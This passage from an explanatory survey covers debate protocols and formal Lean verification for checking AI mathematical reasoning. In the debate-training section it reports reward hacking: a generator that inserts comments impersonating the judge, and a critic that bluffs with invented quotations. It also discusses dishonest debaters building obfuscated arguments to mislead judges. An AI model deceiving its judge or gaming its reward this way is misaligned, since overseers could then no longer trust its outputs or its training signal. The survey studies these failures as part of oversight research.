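*CoVerRL* (2026) drops the reference answers instead. A single model acts as both generator and verifier. It treats its majority answer to each problem as correct. As verifier, it tries to filter out problems where that answer is wrong, and both roles train on the rest. The method plants no errors and relies throughout on the model's own judgments of what is correct. According to *Checking the Checkers*, rewards that a model generates for itself remain limited by what it already believes unless an external check is added.

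The same limit would apply to Self-Play Critic without reference answers. If its solver test used majority answers instead, it would count a rewrite as an error whenever the rewrite moved the solver away from its usual answer, even if that answer was wrong and the rewrite had corrected it.

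## Does debate make hidden errors easier to find?

Debate is meant for questions that nobody has the answer to, unlike the contests in Self-Play Critic and the prover-verifier games, which depend on answers the researchers already have. Two models argue in front of a judge that is weaker than either of them, and the judge's verdict is their only reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train models on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. It is attractive for checking reasoning because an opponent points to the wrong step, and the judge only has to confirm that it is wrong.

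### Ten rounds to find one step

In the basic game, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the debaters train by self-play, usually as two copies of one model. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

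Suppose a calculation applies a simple rule to a number 1,024 times. Alice, the first debater, makes a slip at step 700 and reports a wrong result. Bob, the second, has done the calculation correctly and reports a different one. The judge has time to apply the rule only once. Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for this kind of dispute:

1. Alice states the number she had after step 512. Bob agrees with it, so steps 513 to 1,024 remain in dispute.
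2. Alice states the number after step 768. Bob disagrees, which leaves steps 513 to 768.
3. They go on halving the disputed stretch. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, a single step is left after ten rounds. Alice and Bob agree on the number after step 699 and disagree on the number after step 700.
4. The judge applies the rule to the number after step 699 and sees that Alice is wrong.

Alice can't escape by lying about a midpoint, because at least one half of the disputed stretch must still contain a false step. The debate has produced a correct label for step 700, and the judge only needed to be able to check one step because Bob knew all the right numbers. The method also needs a calculation without randomness, as Irving and colleagues note, and intermediate results that the debaters can state exactly. Reasoning in prose often has no such results.

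Their theorem extends the idea to a much larger class of questions. Let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question q, Alice can win if

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where Alice makes the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. A judge that sees only one model's answer and evidence can settle the questions in NP, whose answers are easy to check. With a debate of polynomially many turns, a suitable judge can settle any question in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

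The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that the debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve all of it. In their only experiment, a small one, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit, competing to influence how an image classifier labeled it. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

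### A flaw that neither debater can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example from formal logic shows how it works. Alice defends a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

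- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Bob knows that F is false, but he doesn't know whether A is, so he can't tell which claim to attack. Alice then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 small claims, and only one is false. In the calculation, Bob always knew which half to dispute, so he was certain to reach the false step. Here he has to guess ten times, so his chance of reaching the false claim is 1 in 1,024.

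The judge can't easily distinguish such an argument from an honest one, because almost every step the judge checks is correct in both. If an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and each is independently correct with probability 0.99, the whole argument is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who accepted arguments like this because every step looked nearly certain would be wrong more often than right. Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. To favour the honest side in some of the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

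They conclude that debate can be trusted only where a random search would find the flaw. This requires an argument that is either small enough to search or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. An ordinary written solution with 20 steps meets the first condition, because a critic can examine every step. It may no longer do so if a step stands for a long argument that the solution leaves out and the debaters have to expand.

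### Replies to the objection

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) replaces the assumption of optimal play with limits on computing time. Its protocols guarantee that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward, even if that debater can use only a polynomial amount of computation. The 1,024-step calculation is a favourable case because Bob can carry it out. But the guarantee covers a limited class of problems. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a model may reach an answer by a short computation that becomes far too long to produce once it is broken into steps a person can judge.

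*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the need for the honest side to know where the flaw is. A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover's argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not greatly affect the truth of the main claim. An honest prover with a stable argument can always win. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with about as much computation as the prover uses. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so it avoids soundness errors but makes completeness errors.

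Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain stability with a majority vote. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing an error. If she says only 50 do, a single mistake may be enough to overturn the claim, and Bob's chance then falls to 1 in 50.

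In their own protocol, Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. They measure sensitivity by a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice keeps every division of the argument within ρ, Bob reaches a false claim after d rounds with probability at least

1 / ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each repetition has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false argument, so about 190 repetitions would expose it 95% of the time. Dividing each claim into 99 parts three times gives 970,299 small claims, too many to check one by one. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy there may depend on Alice's.

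Mathematical proofs benefit least from this. If a conclusion needs all q of its steps, then ρ = q, and random sampling saves nothing over checking each step. A result supported by several independent derivations would be more stable. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same problem if it uses only the judge's answers, with no information about how the judge reaches them. So for a long proof in which no step is redundant, either the honest debater has to know where the error is or the protocol has to exploit some further structure in the problem.

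These guarantees assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. They also don't show that training will produce the strategies they describe. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Does a debate help a judge that stays the same?

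Many early experiments withheld information from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a set-up in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not, but can show the judge verified quotations from it. The baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is right half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

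*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat a judge that answered the question alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A judge of a mathematical solution already has the whole text, so debate cannot help by retrieving evidence.

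Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence on programming problems and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A proposer writes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. None of the models had been trained for debate. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognizing correct answers and for recognizing wrong ones. Macro-F1 here measures verdicts on whole answers, so it is not comparable with ProcessBench scores.

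| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the debater solves | Problems the judge solves | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

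The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before, so debate mainly reduced soundness errors.

The programming pair with the widest gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge gained nothing from debate. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs, and five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds a mathematics test, describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Further rounds of rebuttal made no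 measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. With only one critique, debate amounts to giving the judge a critic whose competence comes from its own earlier training.

People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about unfamiliar science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Guessing would have scored 50%, so debate corrected many false beliefs but left the judges unreliable. Among model judges with no false belief planted in the prompt, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85%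 to 79%, which was not statistically significant.

Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no kind of panel, of any size, significantly improved the models' accuracy. When copies of the same model deliberated, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

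### Training the debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the hidden-story task and reported the first increase in judge accuracy from training debaters. An earlier attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, had not produced a significant increase. Some newer work uses the word "debate" for a discussion followed by a vote, with no judge. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models for this kind of debate on mathematics with checkable answers. On broader reasoning tasks, its best version averaged 73.8% after a round of discussion and 73.6% from a majority vote without discussion.

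The most informative experiment on mathematics with a judge is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the AIME. The model writes a solution as Alice and then a critique of it as Bob, with the critique limited to at most 50 to 150 words. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. The judge stays fixed, and debate training uses no reference answers, although the researchers used them to measure the results.

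Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy began to fall. This is reward hacking, in which a generator gets higher scores from the verifier without reasoning better. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of her solutions contained them when training was 30% complete. With Bob, this behaviour did not appear, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

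Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without Bob, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when the reward came from reference answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because without reference answers a developer wouldn't know when to stop training. They also acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference is.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself, which means much of its contribution came from its own mathematical ability. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried a weaker judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped further. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

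Bob's critiques are less encouraging. Against the stronger judge, he often pointed out steps that Alice had really skipped, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weaker one, he relied mostly on bluffs, including invented quotations from Alice's solution. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They describe concurrent work on easier problems, where the generator became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

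Both can happen at once because training the generator only requires the judge to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, Alice still earns more by being right, even though the judge rejects 70% of her correct solutions. A critic from such a debate could help train a generator but still be useless for labelling steps.

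The rules also gave Bob little reason to find every wrong step. The judge had to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a flawed solution with the right answer should win. Kenton and colleagues point out that this makes judging harder, because a judge that notices a flaw can't reject the solution for that reason and may have to work out the answer itself. They don't report whether debate helps the judge locate wrong steps.

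It is also unclear how much the contest itself matters. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. But they cite another 2026 experiment in which optimizing the critic added little. Instead of training, that experiment selected the best of many sampled arguments.

### Does debate train a better judge?

A debate may help a judge reach better verdicts while it reads without making it a better judge afterwards. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's weights never changed, so any improvement came from the arguments it read. Carro and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over in people by having some judges answer a different question on the same general topic after reading a debate. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0),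 so the result only weakly supports the paper's claim that the benefit transfers.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob with reference answers while keeping Alice fixed. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions directly, he learned to do it well. When they rewarded him for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or rarely changed its verdict. Bob could therefore learn to verify whole solutions well from reference answers, without having to win a debate.

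A developer could instead train the judge on debates. According to Kenton and colleagues, Lang, Huang and Li fine-tuned a weak supervisor on material generated by strong debaters in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). But if the judge's own verdicts were used as training labels, then whenever a debater won by bluffing, the next judge would be trained to accept the same bluff.

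## What can a proof assistant teach a verifier?

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the assumptions and from results already in its library. This makes it much harder to fool than a debate judge, who can be persuaded by an invalid argument. The rules are the same for easy and hard proofs, so the program's verdicts don't become less reliable as the mathematics gets harder. But a proof assistant can check only proofs written in its own formal language, and most generators write prose.

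Researchers deal with this in three ways. They can train the generator to write formal proofs, which makes a learned verifier unnecessary. They can have a model translate prose steps into formal language each time the steps need checking. Or they can use formal checks to label training data for a verifier that later reads only prose.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Most recent work uses the proof assistant Lean, while some earlier work used Isabelle. A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it, usually with a series of commands called tactics. In Lean, the false factorization from the first example becomes the claim that x² − 2x − 8 = (x − 4)(x − 2) for every real number x. Lean's tactic for polynomial identities fails on this claim but succeeds if (x + 2) replaces (x − 2). Lean catches this error, which labels based on final answers miss, because it checks the equation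 itself.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one. It shows only that this proof doesn't establish this statement. The statement may be false, but the proof may also have skipped a detail or used the wrong name for a library theorem.

A successful check proves the formal statement, which may not mean the same as the prose. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, give the example of 1 − 2 + 3. If a model translates the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative, Isabelle evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and the whole expression as 3 instead of 2. A translation can also drop a condition. If a problem asks for the positive number whose square is 4 and the translation leaves out "positive", the wrong answer ±2 becomes provable. The translated assumptions may also contradict each other, for example by requiring both x > 0 and x < 0, and then any conclusion can be proved.

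Autoformalization is automatic translation into a formal language. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) reported that language models translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly into Isabelle's language, a surprisingly large share at the time. Checking the translations is still hard. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests translated theorems numerically and checks them for vacuity, which caught mistakes that every model judge in its experiments missed. But these tests work only on theorems that a computer can evaluate numerically or that already have complete proofs.

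### Proofs written in Lean from the start

If the generator writes its proofs in Lean, the developer can reward the ones that Lean accepts. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, is the best-known example. A common training method is expert iteration, in which a model writes many proofs, the developer fine-tunes it on the ones that pass, and the cycle repeats. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that progress soon stalls because the model finds too few correct proofs of the theorems that remain.

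The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) uses one model both as a conjecturer, which proposes new theorems, and as a prover, which tries to prove them. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains that the conjecturer learns to propose theorems that the current prover can only just prove. A theorem proved once in 50 attempts provides new training data, while one that is never proved provides nothing to learn from. The prover works on these conjectures alongside the original training theorems, as *Bourbaki* (2025) describes.

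STP is much closer to self-play in Go than Self-Play Critic was, because a conjecture counts as proved only if the proof passes a mechanical check. The conjecturer and prover also cooperate, so neither gains by deceiving the other. But the check doesn't ensure that the conjectures are worth proving. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when STP starts from varied statements, and that training can become unstable as the data change.

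A prover trained this way is still no help with an argument in prose, unless something translates the argument first.

### Translating a solution when it needs checking

Zhou and colleagues used translation to choose among 64 prose solutions to the same problem, written by Google's Minerva model. Their method, Don't Trust: Verify, treats each solution as follows:

1. Take the solution's final answer and turn the question into a claim, such as "Show that it is 56."
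2. Have a model translate the claim into Isabelle's language and write an outline of a formal proof that follows the prose solution. Do this ten times.
3. Discard a translation if its assumptions are contradictory, which Isabelle tests by trying to prove "False" from them, or if a model judges it unfaithful to the question.
4. Let Isabelle's automated provers fill in the small steps that the outline leaves out. The solution counts as verified if any of the ten attempts succeeds.

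The final answer is the most common one among the verified solutions, or among all 64 if none passes. Averaged over five sets of school and competition problems, the method got 65.0% right, compared with 61.5% for ordinary majority voting. With GPT-3.5 translating the questions, it got 68.2%.

Most of this improvement comes from checking answers rather than steps. When Zhou and colleagues left out the proof outlines, so that Isabelle had to prove each answer without following the solution, accuracy fell from 31.9% to 29.2% on number theory and by about one point on two sets of algebra problems. Accepting a solution if any of ten attempts succeeds makes soundness errors more likely. If each translation had an independent 5% chance of turning a wrong claim into a provable one, then without the filters a wrong solution would pass about 40% of the time.

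Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, translate the steps individually. If a step turns one inequality into another, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that assumes the old inequality and concludes the new one. A separate model then has up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ends in one of four states:

- It makes no claim that needs checking.
- The translation failed.
- Lean accepted a proof.
- The translation succeeded, but the prover found no proof.

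The last state is ambiguous. Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 translated steps from solutions to 500 competition problems, and the prover proved 81.2% of them. The rest presumably include wrong steps, correct steps with bad translations, and correct steps that the prover couldn't prove. Liu and colleagues therefore train a very small network to predict from the sequence of states whether the final answer is right, rather than treating the states as step labels. The training uses about 2,000 solutions whose answers they had compared with reference answers, so the method still depends on them.

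They tested it on 500 MATH problems by choosing one of five Llama 3.1 solutions to each. The formal score alone picked a correct answer 55.1% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Math-Shepherd's PRM. Combining the formal score with a PRM gave 60.0%, but combining a PRM with an ordinary outcome reward model gave 59.6%, so most of that gain could have come from combining any two scores. The formal score helped more with solutions by a DeepSeek model, giving 52.4% against 50.1%.

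These checks took an average of one translation and seven proof attempts per step. Liu and colleagues estimate that this is four to eight times as many model calls as a PRM needs, and they acknowledge that the extra computation is an obstacle to using the method as a reward in reinforcement learning. Using the formal checker only to prepare training data would avoid these extra calls during reinforcement learning.

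### Learning from formal steps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, avoid translation by starting from problems that are already formal. In their method, FoVer, a model writes a formal solution and a program labels every step. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and a model tries to prove C:

1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
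2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

To check a step, the program looks for a case where everything the step relies on is true and its conclusion is false. No such case exists for step 1, so the step is valid. One exists for step 2, with B true and C false. Step 2 is invalid because it cites the wrong premise, even though C follows from the premises. Continuations sampled from step 2 would probably still reach the right answer, so a Monte Carlo label would miss this error.

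Kamoi and colleagues labelled 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Half the data are logic problems checked by Z3, an automatic solver, and half are Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems. They trained two PRMs on these steps and tested them on reasoning written in ordinary prose. The ProcessBench figures below give the probability, as a percentage, that the PRM scores a random correct step above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50. They are not F1 scores. The other rows show how often the PRM chose a correct answer from seven solutions.

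| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Llama, FoVer | Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | Qwen, FoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Mathematics in prose | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Logic in prose | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
| Schedules, moving objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

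Both PRMs became much better at telling right steps from wrong ones in mathematical prose, although neither had trained on prose solutions. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that this works because a PRM outputs the same labels, "correct" or "incorrect", whatever language the step is in.

The last three rows show results on tasks unlike the training data. Llama improved clearly on two and got slightly worse on the knowledge questions. Qwen barely changed on the same two, and its gain on the knowledge questions was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that the training generalizes across tasks therefore rests mostly on Llama's results.

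Formal labels can also make a verifier too strict. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which was harmless because the answer only had to be a whole number in that range. The untrained Llama model scored the step 1.00 and the FoVer version scored it 0.68.

### Pairing every sentence with a line of Lean

FoVer's verifier learns from formal text and has to judge prose. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, remove this mismatch by having a model write each proof in both languages at once. They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements, most of them from two public collections. Each theorem then went through these stages:

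1. A Claude model writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step has a sentence of ordinary mathematics and the Lean command that carries it out. The model gets one attempt and sees no output from Lean.
2. Lean checks the formal proof. If it fails, the error message points to one step.
3. A second model call reads the proof and Lean's output. If the proof passed, the model checks that the prose describes the same argument. If the proof failed, the model decides whether the mathematics or only the code is at fault. It may repair faulty code once, without changing the mathematics.
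4. Every step before the first mathematical error gets the label "correct". That step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".

The verifier trains only on the prose and the labels. The models writing the proofs don't see Lean's output, because they would then fix their mistakes or give up. The researchers also never ask for mistakes, so the errors are ones the models make while trying to prove something. This avoids the main weakness of planted errors, but all the mistakes come from Claude models and may not resemble those of other models.

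The second model call is necessary because correct mathematics often fails to compile. One proof used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but Lean rejected the line because the library theorem's name was written in a form that the installed version didn't accept. The researchers excluded this proof from the corpus, along with every other proof whose first failure was one of four kinds of coding problem.

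The final corpus has 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 labelled steps. No person labelled any of them, but people supplied most of the theorems and wrote the library that Lean relies on.

A verifier could learn to predict these labels without checking any mathematics. About 93% of the incorrect proofs come from one collection of theorems and 75% of the correct ones from another, so it could get most labels right by recognizing the collection. To prevent this, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated proofs in training until each collection had equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones. They also removed proofs whose first wrong step contains words that reveal the error, such as "unjustified". This filter isn't perfect, since the wrong step in one of their examples includes the phrase "the weak point of this attempted construction".

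### Rewarding the right labels

The verifier is a Qwen3 model that reasons in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole proof. It learns by reinforcement learning. For a proof that contains an error, let R_c be the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The reward is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · v,

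where v is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. For a proof with no error, the product R_c · R_i is replaced by 1 if the verifier accepts every step, and by 0 if it doesn't.

In the paper's example, steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect, and the verifier flags only step 6. It labels all four correct steps correctly, so R_c = 1, but only one of the two incorrect steps, so R_i = 0.5. The verdict is right, so the reward is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65.

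Multiplying the two shares discourages strategies such as giving every step the same label. On this proof, a verifier that accepted every step would get 0, and one that rejected every step would get only the 0.3 for the verdict. The reward is still less strict than ProcessBench, which would give no credit for finding the error one step late.

### Better on proofs, no better on ordinary solutions

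Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared Lean's labels with human ones by training two copies of Qwen3-4B in the same way and for the same number of updates, one on their corpus and one on PRM800K. They trained a third copy to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers.

| Qwen3-4B | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | PRMBench | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 53.8 | 42.5 | 74.3 |
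| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 41.5 | 71.2 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 57.0 | 43.3 | 83.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 47.4 | 74.9 |

LeanPRM-Bench has 200 proofs that the researchers kept out of training, and the score is the share of them in which the verifier labels every step correctly. For Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, the score is the average of the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts and the share of flawed ones it rejects. The PRMBench score is the share of first errors the verifier locates, and the ProcessBench score is the usual F1.

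The LeanPRM verifier beat the PRM800K verifier on every benchmark except ProcessBench. Learning to solve problems didn't help with verification. Some of the improvement on Hard2Verify probably comes from better formatting, since answers in the wrong format count as wrong and the untrained model scored 37.1, below the 50 that guessing would score. Formatting matters less for the comparison between the two trained verifiers, though the paper doesn't report how often the PRM800K verifier made formatting mistakes.

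The two verifiers also differ in how easily they accept a proof. On IMO-GradingBench, the PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of proofs, although human graders had marked only about 30% as fully correct. When choosing one of 16 proofs of the same problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4% for random choice. The LeanPRM verifier's 3.5-point improvement over chance is a small gain for anyone who wants to select good proofs.

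On ProcessBench, training on LeanPRM hardly changed the score, while training on PRM800K raised it by almost nine points. PRM800K has an advantage because its solutions resemble the short ones in ProcessBench. The researchers attribute most of the gap to a difference in marking rules, but they haven't tested this directly. Lean rejects a true step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. During a longer training run, the number of steps the verifier flagged before the first error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 at one point to 379 later. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also fit a verifier trained on sound steps labeled "incorrect".

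### Are the labels right?

The researchers tested their labels with two audits in which Claude Opus 5 read proofs without seeing the labels. In the first, it read about 100 proofs from the corpus before they removed the coding problems. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

In the second audit, Opus 5 judged steps that Lean had flagged, 30 from each of six classes of error. It judged between 23 and 28 of the 30 sound in each of the four classes of coding problem, so the researchers removed those classes. They kept the two largest classes of mathematical error, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, where it judged 13 of the 30 sound in each. They explain that most of the 13 are correct steps that failed for formal reasons and were misclassified by the second model call.

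Thirteen out of 30 is 43%, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 61%. The two classes make up about half of the errors left after filtering. If Opus 5 is right about them and every other label is correct, roughly a fifth of the incorrect proofs still have a sound step marked as the first error. All later steps get the label "incorrect" too, so in a 14-step proof, a false alarm at step 5 can mislabel ten sound steps.

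So Lean's "correct" labels are much more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. A verifier trained on these labels should make few soundness errors but may make many completeness errors. Even the "correct" labels aren't perfect, because Lean has placeholder commands that let a proof compile with parts missing. A search found one of these commands in a training proof labelled "correct".

Nobody outside the Claude family checked the labels. Claude models wrote the proofs, and another Claude model audited them. If the auditor shares a blind spot with the models that wrote the proofs, it could accept faulty steps, and the audit would then overstate how many of Lean's rejections were mistaken. An audit by mathematicians, even of a few hundred steps, would be much more informative.

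Four commercial models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, all mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. Either these proofs are unusually hard to check or some of the labels are questionable. One published example suggests the labels are questionable. The theorem concerns 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 23. There are nine primes up to 23, and recording whether each appears an odd or even number of times in a number's factorization gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a perfect square. Step 5 claims that any n of these numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns.

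The prose claim in this step is true and soundly argued, but the benchmark labels the step an unjustified assumption, and Lean rejected its formal version. The prose argues that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must match, so one can set that pair aside and repeat. The formal version lists the pairs by the square root of their product, which is a stronger claim because two pairs can have the same root, as 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 do. The prose doesn't make this stronger claim until step 6, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected, so they seem to be right and the label wrong.

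In another of the 26, a proof stops before reaching its conclusion. The last step is only "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i", which can't be false. The benchmark marks it as incorrect because the proof is incomplete, and none of the commercial models followed that rule.

A verifier trained on the same kind of labels can learn such rules, which may partly explain its lead on LeanPRM-Bench. The trained 4B model scored 74.7 there, above Claude Sonnet 5's 71.7. On IMO-GradingBench, which has human grades, it scored 66.4, below Sonnet 5's 80.7. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues accept that the four outside benchmarks provide most of the evidence.

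They also acknowledge that they didn't train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge, so they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from Lean and how much from practising on proofs. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, so training on any reasonable set of labelled proofs might have beaten training on PRM800K on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench. Labelling these proofs with the step votes of Rahman and colleagues would be a natural test.

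### Reasoning with no formal counterpart

Some steps contain no claim that a program could check. "To find the roots, factor the left-hand side" is a plan, and Liu and colleagues' method has a separate state for steps like this. A bad plan can make the rest of a solution useless even if every statement is true.

A formal check also can't determine whether a problem was read correctly. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a herd of camels and dromedaries has 180 heads and 304 humps, with two humps for each camel and one for each dromedary. The translation gives two equations, and Isabelle can confirm that they imply 56 dromedaries, but not that they describe the herd. For word problems, where misreading is a common error, a person or a model still has to check that the equations match the text.

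Other reasoning could be formalized in principle, but the libraries don't yet make this practical. Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability because Isabelle had limited support for them. A high-school probability question may need measure theory before anyone can state it in a proof assistant. Liu and colleagues report similar limits for geometry and combinatorics in Lean. Only 873 of their 30,809 translated steps concerned geometry, and the prover succeeded on fewer of these than on any other kind. The theorems in LeanPRM are mostly algebra, inequalities and number theory, with some calculus and combinatorics, so its verifier was trained on little from other fields.

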